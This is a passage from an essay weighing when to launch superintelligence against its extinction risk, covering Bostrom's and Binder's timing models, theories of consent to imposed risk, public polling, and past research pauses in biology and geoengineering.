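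The result depends heavily on not discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by one year lowers its value by 3 per cent. Avoiding a percentage point of extinction risk is then worth about four months of delay. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting, but it fails at a constant rate as high as 3 per cent, his later "medium" value.

In the same paper, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to enjoy the far future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He calls that a large disaster, though comparable with poverty or disease. If people now alive had even a 1 per cent chance of living that long, they could lose an enormous amount through extinction, but also by dying of old age before the technology arrived. People who hold the person-affecting view would then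 have to balance speed against safety, as in the 2026 models.

Future generations mostly don't count on the person-affecting view, because what we do now affects who meets whom and when they have children. Two different policies will eventually lead to two different sets of people, so our choice will make hardly anyone in the distant future worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Binder's rule

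*Astronomical Waste* treats delay as a loss of time. But humanity could go extinct from another cause during the wait. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, weighs that background risk against the risk of launching.

The aim in Binder's model is to maximise the chance that humanity both survives the wait and survives the launch. Call the yearly background risk of extinction x. One more year of waiting lowers humanity's chance of surviving by a fraction x, while a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a fraction p × r/(1 − p). People should wait until the second has fallen to the level of the first, which happens when the launch risk is

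p* = x / (x + r)

This is almost the person-affecting rule, with the extinction rate in place of the individual death rate. But if the extinction rate x is 0.1 per cent a year, Bostrom's individual death rate of 1 in 40 a year is 25 times as high. The table starts from a launch risk of 50 per cent and uses the same rates of safety progress for both rules.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Counting only people alive now | Counting only humanity's survival |
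|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch today, at 50% | wait 170 years, launch at 9% |
| 10% | wait 9.4 years, launch at 19% | wait 38 years, launch at 0.9% |
| 50% | wait 3.9 years, launch at 3.4% | wait 8.4 years, launch at 0.14% |

At a background risk of 1 per cent a year, the 38-year wait drops to 17 years. So someone who puts humanity's survival first may still want to hurry if they think the world is already very dangerous.

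Binder also points out that people who care mainly about their own survival will launch at a higher risk than is best for humanity, so a safety improvement can lead them to launch too soon. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the launch risk from 30 per cent to 15 and everyone learns about it. In the middle row, a self-interested group would launch once the risk fell to 19 per cent, whereas humanity would do best to wait until it fell to 0.9 per cent. The group therefore launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited a few more years, until the risk fell to 19 per cent, so humanity is still slightly safer with the technique. But if the technique had cut the risk only from 20 per cent to 18.9, the safety gain would be tiny and the launch would come half a year sooner.

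If safety work achieves nothing, any launch with some chance of success is better in the model than never launching, since a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain eventually. This result is odd because at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and the model gives those years no value.

How the risk falls over time matters here too. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by about one percentage point a year. He puts the risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 0.0001 per cent a year. If those were the only other dangers, people should wait the full 50 years it would take for the risk from superintelligence to reach zero. He thinks a year's delay does more harm than good only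 if it adds more than about 1 per cent to the other risks. Under Binder's rule, this threshold starts at 2 per cent, because a launch with a one-in-two chance of failing gives only half as much protection. Both thresholds are at least 10,000 times the natural risk, so the case for hurrying depends on dangers that people create, such as engineered plagues.

### Does faster growth shorten the danger?

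Binder's rule treats the background risk as fixed, but that risk could rise or fall as technology advances. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) develops the idea.

Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger is then the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. If humanity needs a century to get through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving. Moving twice as fast cuts the time to 50 years and raises the chance to 90 per cent. Stopping halfway leaves the yearly risk in place for ever, so humanity eventually dies out. In this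 model, faster progress is safer because humanity spends fewer years in danger, even though the most dangerous years come sooner.

Growth could also help by making people richer. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk might then rise at first and later fall, as pollution often does when a country develops. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

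The argument proves less about when to launch, though, than that line suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of living with a technology from the danger of developing it, such as by building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. If doubling the pace of development exactly doubles the yearly danger from development, each discovery carries the same risk at any speed, and hurrying makes no direct difference. If it more than doubles that danger, hurrying may do harm. They call the overall effect ambiguous.

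They also show that faster growth can be disastrous if safety improves with time instead of with technology. In their example, a safety policy lowers the danger on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving forever, but faster growth outpaces the policy and reduces that chance to zero. In Bostrom's timing models, safety also improves with time, so the case for faster growth doesn't apply to them.

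According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, the main result is about a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together. A society that delayed one dangerous technology while continuing medicine, vaccines and safety research would not be stagnating. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. That overall rate does not determine how fast each technology should advance.

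Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in a comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, doubts the argument about wealth because the model treats safety policy as though the whole world chose it together to maximise everyone's welfare. Real governments compete, and a rich one may still neglect a danger whose harm falls mostly on others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from ever falling. Even Aschenbrenner allowed in an early draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research rapidly becomes less productive.

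### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom responds that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He repeated the line in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, adding that this had been humanity's experience for several hundred thousand years.

Levy objected that in the first case no more people would be born. According to Futurism, a technology news site, Bostrom said that he had been very concerned with that himself, but that the new paper is about what would be best for people who already exist.

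Everyone dies in both slogans, but in different ways. Without a launch, the people now alive will probably die one at a time over about the next century, while others are born. About twice as many people are born each year as die. In the catastrophe, everyone dies together and no one is born afterward. In the history that Bostrom mentions, every earlier generation has died, but another has always followed it.

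Bostrom is right that the world without superintelligence isn't safe. People will die in either case, and a person aged 85 has little to lose from an earlier death. But his slogan makes the two outcomes sound equal, which they aren't, even for people now alive. Without a launch, they live 40 more years on average, and most of their children grow up. Many have also spent their lives on things they expect to outlast them, such as a family, a school or a body of research. If what happens to those things is part of a person's interests, they lose more from extinction than their remaining years.

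### The dispute over leaving out future people

Some critics in the forum discussion took that argument further. They said that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a paper about what is good for existing people can't assume that they don't. They pointed out that governments plan for climate change over decades and for nuclear waste over centuries. They also suggested that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if people now alive lived happily until they died.

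Bostrom answered that voters and governments come much closer to serving existing citizens than to serving every possible future person equally. They spend far more on present needs than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to their successors. His critics agreed that governments don't treat future people equally, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends.

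The critics are right about that, and about the paper's wording. The title limits the paper to existing people, and the text leaves the impersonal view for later work, but the conclusion compares superintelligence to surgery rather than roulette without adding "if only existing people count". Bostrom defended the project by saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in several earlier papers. That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but a reader who wants to know when to launch still needs both views.

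Some of Bostrom's supporters object just as strongly to the impersonal view. They argue that if 10²³ potential people count as much as living people, the eight billion now alive count for almost nothing, and that no acceptable morality treats living people that way.

One can give the future some weight without letting it outweigh everything else. The next table mixes the two rules from the table of Binder's results, assuming 10 per cent progress and a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. It compares the value of humanity's future with the value of the long lives that a successful launch would give everyone now alive.

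| Value of humanity's future | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9.4 years | 19% |
| a tenth as much as those long lives | 10 years | 17% |
| as much | 16 years | 9% |
| ten times as much | 31 years | 2% |
| so much that nothing else matters | 38 years | 0.9% |

If each year of a future person's life counts the same as a year of ours, a world with today's population would reach the value in the third row in 1,400 years, so that value doesn't require galaxies full of people. Someone who expects humanity to last that long and counts future people at full value has reason to wait nearly twice as long as the person-affecting rule recommends.

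## Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

All these calculations estimate what would be good for people, without considering whether people agree to the risk. In medicine, benefit and consent are separate questions. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway has wronged her even if she recovers.

### What a research subject agrees to

The Nuremberg Code is the best-known statement of the consent rule for research. American judges wrote it in 1947, after trying German doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent, free of pressure and deceit, and well enough informed to understand the experiment's purpose and the hazards researchers can reasonably expect.

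The Code also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" when the researchers are subjects themselves. The people who launched a dangerous technology would run the same risk as everyone else, but their willingness to risk their own lives doesn't replace anyone else's consent.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets medical researchers consult families and community leaders, but they can't enrol a competent adult who hasn't freely agreed. By that standard, a majority vote isn't informed consent, because the people who lost the vote didn't agree.

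### Research on people who cannot be asked

A patient whose heart has stopped can't consent to a trial of a new way to restart it, but without such trials doctors would never find out which methods work. Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed emergency research without consent under a long list of conditions. The table lists the main ones.

| Condition of the American rule | Could a global launch meet it? |
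|---|---|
| The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Yes for the gravely ill, but a healthy 20-year-old is in no emergency |
| The patients can't consent because of their condition, and there is no time to reach someone who can decide for them | No. Most adults could answer if somebody asked |
| Researchers can't tell in advance who the patients will be | No. Everyone would be a subject |
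| Earlier research supports a direct benefit to the patients, and the risks are reasonable | Disputed |
| The trial would be impracticable if it needed consent | Yes, if a single refusal could stop the launch |
| Researchers consult the communities the patients will come from, and publish the plans and risks beforehand | Yes |
| An independent committee monitors the results | Only up to the launch |

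The American rule for emergency research lets researchers proceed without asking for consent because the patient is unconscious and treatment cannot wait. With a launch, the obstacle to asking people is that they might refuse, and no rule of research ethics accepts that as a reason not to ask.

Consultation is the condition a launch could most easily meet, but it gives people less power than it seems to. Researchers hold meetings or run surveys, and a review board then decides, without needing the community's approval. In an American trial of a blood substitute in the 2000s, residents who objected could wear a bracelet so that ambulance crews would leave them out. People who objected to a launch would have no way to opt out, because the risk would fall on everyone.

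### When is it wrong to put someone at risk?

Outside medicine, people put each other at risk all the time without asking. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of driving to work and giving someone the flu. Even playing outside could lead to an infection that wipes out humanity. If every risk imposed without consent wronged somebody, all of this would be forbidden. But if a good enough expected outcome makes a risk acceptable, there is no point in asking for consent.

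In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating injury must be before exposing someone to the risk also violates their rights. He found no natural place to draw the line, and he doubted that one probability could apply to every harm, since people might tolerate a chance of a bruise that they wouldn't tolerate if the harm were death.

Nozick's partial answer was compensation. Society may stop a man with epilepsy from driving because a seizure could kill someone, but it owes him compensation for the disadvantage. By similar reasoning, people who block a launch might owe something to the sick people it could have cured, such as much more funding for ordinary medical research. This stretches Nozick's principle, since he had ordinary activities like driving in mind. If a launch went ahead and killed everyone, nobody would be left to give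 or receive compensation.

Decker is right that a risk to others doesn't by itself rule out a launch. But the comparison with driving justifies only small risks. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly one person in 7,000. In the main timing example, the best launch date for people now alive comes when the risk is 19 per cent, which is about 1,300 times the yearly risk of dying in a road crash and would be taken in a single day.

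### A fair exchange of risks

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. This right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another, but each is better off than if none of them could drive. A factory that poisons a village and sends its profits elsewhere does not meet it, however large the profits are.

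A launch fits this test badly in one respect, because a handful of companies or governments would expose eight billion people to a risk of death, and hardly any of those people impose a comparable risk in return. The launch could still be to everyone's advantage if everyone got the cures, so the test would at least require developers to guarantee that poor countries received them too.

Whether a launch works to someone's advantage also depends on the alternative. If the 20-year-old in the table of launch dates by age values every year equally, even a very risky launch today is better for her than no launch ever. But a launch in two years would be far worse for her than one on her best date. The early launch could count as an advantage or a serious loss, and Hansson's criterion doesn't specify which comparison to use.

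### Frick's vaccines

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that some risks nobody has consented to can be justified by each person's prospects before the risk is taken. Contractualists hold that an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects, considering people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one vaccine. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying. Frick chooses the second. A parent thinking only of her own child would choose it too, so the choice is justifiable to every child.

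If the second vaccine instead failed only in 1,000 children whom doctors could already identify, about as many children would die as before. But Frick thinks it would be wrong to use this vaccine, because no one could justify that choice to those 1,000.

The main objection is that the policy can't be justified to the victims in the first case either. Among a million children, about 1,000 will almost certainly die, each so that others can keep the use of a leg. If a blood test identified them the day before, the right policy would change, even though the test wouldn't change what happens to any child. Critics think a child's claim shouldn't depend on whether doctors can identify her beforehand.

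The objection is weaker against a launch that either saves everyone or kills everyone, because nobody dies so that somebody else can live. Frick's view also counts against lotteries such as the plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity to benefit the rest. He requires a policy to be justifiable at every stage, and after the draw nobody could justify the killing to those who lost.

His method is difficult to apply because people's prospects differ. With the death rates used for the table of launch dates by age, the 80-year-old's best chance of getting the long life is about 53 per cent, from a launch in just over two years, while the 20-year-old's is 94 per cent, from a launch in 28 years. Someone comparing complaints one at a time might choose the date that minimizes the larger of the two people's losses, measured from their best chances. That date is a little under nine years away, when each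 loses about 14 percentage points.

The nine-year compromise may be fair, but neither party has agreed to it. Frick's example avoids this problem because young children can't consent, so somebody has to decide for them. But most people affected by a launch are adults, who could refuse a gamble even if it is good for them, as a patient can refuse an operation.

### Häggström's demand for collective consent

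Olle Häggström, who doubted that ordinary people would accept Bostrom's gamble, has made the fullest case for asking them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with an example in which you and two relatives are in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all three of you.

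You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the language model GPT-5. The driver at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake.

The taxi example is a stronger argument for asking people's consent than for any particular answer. Häggström admits that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the family might well tell the driver to jump it.

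Häggström accepts that some risks can be imposed without consent. He would let a driver take a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash without asking, and he adds that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. He asks where the limit lies between 1 in 10³⁰ and 1 per cent, or whether it is higher still. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and gives his own as 2 per cent.

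Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he warns against applying any such figure to one release at a time. If each new model had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity and developers accepted that risk each time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, so consent to one launch can't count as consent to the next.

Häggström rejects a requirement of unanimous consent. He argues that if every person could veto a project that affects many people, large projects would stop, along with the progress that has made people richer. He cites Hansson, who argued in 2006 that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, is a poor fit for decisions on this scale, and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would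 take elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters understood it, and he wrote that neither condition held in 2025.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström calls the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum before the most momentous act in history. He complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and thinks this suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset".

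Bostrom discusses people's interests at length, but he never asks what entitles the company leaders and policymakers he mentions to decide on a pause. That is a real omission, but the charge of elitism goes too far. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and one can work out which launch date would be best for people without claiming a right to impose it. A policymaker who used the paper as a reason to launch would still need a separate argument about consent.

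### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a similar demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its early backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

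The Statement is stricter than Häggström's demand for a majority. If most people knowingly accepted a 19 per cent risk of extinction in the hope of a much longer life, that would meet Häggström's demand but not the Statement's, because no scientist could call the launch safe. The ban also covers development, so it would rule out Bostrom's plan of building the system first and pausing before the launch. The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in".

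Three days earlier, the institute had published a poll of 2,000 American adults, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The pollsters described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", then told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

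| What the poll asked about superhuman AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is "ending disease, aging, and death" a good or bad reason to develop it? | 58% good, 22% bad |
| Is "potential extinction of humanity" a good or bad reason *not* to develop it? | 66% good, 23% bad |
| How should it be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |

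These questions don't reveal how much risk people would accept. Someone who thinks extinction is a good reason not to develop the technology might still accept a 1 per cent chance of it, or might reject even a one-in-a-million chance. The third question presents a choice between safe, controllable AI and dangerous AI, and leaves out how many people would die of disease before anyone could prove AI safe.

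The wording may also have confused people. Nearly a quarter said that possible extinction was a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably lost track of the double negative or meant that extinction would be bad.

The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that only 5 per cent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but this figure covers just the people who want the technology "as quickly as possible". Including those who would be content with normal business processes raises it to 16 per cent, which is still a small minority. Sixty-four per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

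Häggström wants informed voters, and the poll shows that the result could depend heavily on who counts as informed. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79 per cent called extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. But people who *described themselves* as having advanced or expert knowledge were unusually willing to support unrestricted development (46 per cent), as were people who work in AI (52 per cent).

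The poll also fits poorly with Bostrom's argument that old people have the most reason to want an early launch. The group that wanted to ban superhuman AI or hold it back until proven safe was older than average, and the group that wanted to go ahead was younger. People's opinions can differ from their interests, and perhaps many older people would change their minds if they believed they would get 1,400 years of good health, but anyone seeking their consent has to ask them with the beliefs they hold now.

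A later poll suggests that few people have thought hard about the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. This doesn't establish consent, because people who think a danger is likely may also think that their vote can't affect it. The respondents also all live in one country, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people.

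### Those who die waiting

Defenders of an early launch can reply that if launching without consent wrongs the people it might kill, delaying without consent may also wrong the 170,000 people who die each day in the meantime. A rule that requires consent to launch but not to wait seems to favour whichever choice is the status quo.

The usual answer, which defenders of precaution also give, is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a rescuer driving to save five people from drowning. He may leave one other person who needs help to die along the way, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road. Consent is permission for something other people do to you. A patient who dies of cancer during a delay has suffered a terrible loss, but the cancer killed her, and she had no right to make everyone else risk their lives for a cure.

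That answer is strong when the killing is certain, as in Foot's road case, but less decisive when there is only a risk of death. Ambulance drivers speed through towns to save patients, which slightly endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, and few people want to stop them. Unless causing a death is infinitely worse than allowing one, which would forbid ambulances from speeding too, the distinction makes a launch harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

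The worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, the safer the technology must be before launch. Suppose a failed launch takes 40 years of life from each person, and each of those years counts several times over because someone caused the loss. The table uses the assumptions of the main timing example, in which a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

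| Weight on years taken by a failed launch | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10 | 77% | 11.5 years | 15% |
| 100 | 25% | 22 years | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 41 years | 0.6% |

Someone who thinks causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one should wait only two years longer. The distinction makes a large difference only when the factor is about 100 or more, mainly because the assumed benefit is so large. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, a factor of 10 would already lower the highest acceptable risk from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent.

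The distinction also gets harder to apply when a government bans a launch that a company was ready to carry out, because the government is then stopping someone else from trying to help the sick. A person who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than let the swimmer die. He might be justified if the lifeguard's method could drown everyone on the beach, but he would still owe the swimmer a justification. So the symmetry reply is partly right. The dying can't demand that everyone else take the risk, but they are owed a reason for the delay and a say in how long it lasts.

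### A veto for one person or one country

Requiring everyone's consent would leave dying people with no effective say. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000. A single person could keep a treatment from everyone else, for a bad reason or for none, or offer to sell their consent.

Giving the veto to countries would help less than one might expect. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of approving a launch, there would be only a 14 per cent chance that all of them approved. Governments also don't always represent their people, so a dictator's approval would be weak evidence that his citizens had agreed.

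A majority vote would prevent one person from blocking the launch, but it raises the question of who gets to vote. About three in ten people are children. If they can't vote, about seven in ten adults would have to support the launch to make up a majority of the world's population. The dying could vote, but under 1 per cent of people die in any one year, so the others could outvote them every year, even though they would eventually be in the same position. A minority that voted against the launch would be even worse off, because it couldn't opt out of the result.

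Any country able to launch alone would have the opposite power, because it could end the wait for everyone however the others had voted. A launch can't be undone, whereas a country that blocks one this year can change its mind next year, although too late for the people who have died in the meantime. That is another reason to require more than a bare majority for a launch. It is also a reason to repeat the vote regularly, so that no single refusal permanently denies the technology to sick people.

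## Pauses in practice and how they can go wrong

People can choose a launch date by vote or calculation, but companies and governments then have to keep to it. Bostrom admits that his models assume somebody can set the date. In reality nobody fully controls it, and trying to delay a launch can itself do harm. Biologists have twice halted part of their research for fear of what might escape from it, so we can check some of these worries against experience.

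### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

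In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask for limits on other genetics research. It had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied.

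About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

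Researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules several times from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The halt had a lot in its favour. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and hardly any company had a product at stake. The letter proposed a meeting early the next year, so researchers knew when they would discuss the next step. The delay caused few deaths, if any, because diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The danger was probably small all along, so we can't credit the pause with preventing a disaster.

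### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011 two groups of virologists, one Dutch and one American, announced that they had adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, but the halt lasted a year.

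In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. It did so after a series of accidents at its own laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. Ordinary testing of natural strains could continue, and agencies could exempt work they thought urgent for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them resume.

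In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review such proposals one at a time. This did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. The argument resumed in 2019 when *Science* reported that the panel had privately approved two bird flu projects. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

The two halts ended so differently partly because researchers could use mice in a sealed laboratory to test the main fear about recombinant DNA. Nobody can safely test whether an altered flu virus would cause a pandemic in people, so three years of reports left the experts about as divided as before.

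### When the cost of waiting grows

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It could work within months, but it might also disrupt rainfall, and if people stopped after decades of use, the warming it had hidden would return quickly.

In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity treaty agreed to hold off on geoengineering until there was adequate science and regulation, with an exception for small studies. They reaffirmed the agreement, which isn't binding, in 2024. Even small studies have struggled to go ahead. A Harvard team cancelled a test flight of its equipment over Sweden in 2021 after objections from Sámi representatives and environmental groups, and gave up the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

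Meanwhile the world warms by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade. After a 20-year halt, returning to today's temperature would require offsetting an extra half a degree, with a larger dose of particles and larger side effects. The harm of waiting grows here, as it does with an aneurysm but not in Bostrom's main model. This makes a halt on *research* especially risky, because the pressure to launch builds while nobody finds out whether launching is safe.

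### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom sorts AI pauses by who imposes them. He is most comfortable with a leading developer that slows down and uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though the competitor might then agree to stop too if the case for caution is strong enough. But Bostrom thinks the leader's advantage is at most a few months, and it isn't clear who the leader is.

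A short lead could still be worth having if safety work goes fastest just after the system is finished, as he expects. The table uses the made-up rates of progress from the earlier example of a late pause.

| Pause once the system exists | Launch risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| six weeks | 38% |
| three months | 28% |
| six and a half months | 23% |
| 15 months (the best pause in that example) | 14% |

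A government moratorium can last longer than any company's lead. It can also outlast its usefulness, which Bostrom thinks is more likely if a mass movement against AI brings it about than if officials impose it to solve a practical problem. If the armed forces are exempt, research may move into secret military programmes. A government could instead allow a launch once the system meets a safety standard, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

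An international ban would close most of those gaps and stop the most optimistic of several developers from launching alone. It would also leave nowhere for the work to continue, so Bostrom thinks it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He looks more favourably on a smaller deal in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

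The recombinant DNA halt fits none of the three, because almost a whole profession stopped together without a law or a treaty. That is probably the best kind of pause, but it is hard to imagine among companies with billions of dollars at stake.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. That hasn't happened in biology, where flu researchers paused their work in 2012 and the government still imposed pauses in 2014 and 2025. Bostrom also worries that people who call for a pause will lose credibility if nobody listens and no disaster follows. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. None did, but the idea had far more support inside the companies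 by 2026.

An early pause can still waste time if there is nothing to study yet. Berg's early halt worked only because researchers could already test for the dangers they feared.

The more serious worry is that a pause may stop careful people and leave the work to careless ones. In a small example from geoengineering, a start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone, while the Harvard team waited for permission. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. The 2014 pause covered only American public money, so foreign governments and private funders could carry on. Its wording also left gaps. In 2016 NIH officials let an American group go on making hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly in Wuhan, because they didn't expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. People still argue about whether that was right.

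The harm done by letting a rival launch first depends on how much riskier the rival's launch would be. Suppose a careful developer could launch today with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and launch with a 45 per cent risk. In Bostrom's main example, the deaths during that year do as much harm as adding about 1.2 percentage points of risk. If a careless rival would launch with an 80 per cent risk, the pause does more harm than good once it raises the chance that the rival launches first by more than about 11 percentage points.

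Bostrom also fears an *overhang*. If AI development stops but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends. With computing power growing fourfold each year, they would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause. Neither biological precedent tests this well. Genetic engineering did grow quickly after the rules loosened, but doubling a biologist's equipment doesn't make the bacteria more dangerous. The obvious remedy is to keep some rules in force after the pause to limit how fast developers may scale up.

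The last danger is that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen without anybody choosing it. People discount the near future steeply, so on each launch date they might decide to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few decades. By the time those decades are up, others with the same reasons will have replaced them.

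The recombinant DNA rules loosened within a few years. The funding pause ended after three years, although it later resumed. The geoengineering agreement comes closest to Bostrom's fear, since it has no end date and nobody has defined what counts as "adequate" science. A review date and a test that could end the pause both seem to help.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it has a sizeable chance of becoming a permanent ban. In the main timing example, launching today is worth 700 expected years of life, waiting 9.4 years is worth 910, and never launching is worth 40. The pause is better than launching today as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below 24 per cent. If the risk today is 99 per cent, launching now is worth only 14 years, so even a pause that was certain to become permanent would be better.

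### The AI pauses of 2026

AI developers tried several short pauses in 2026. Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards fell short. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That rule makes sense for one company, but if every developer followed it and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

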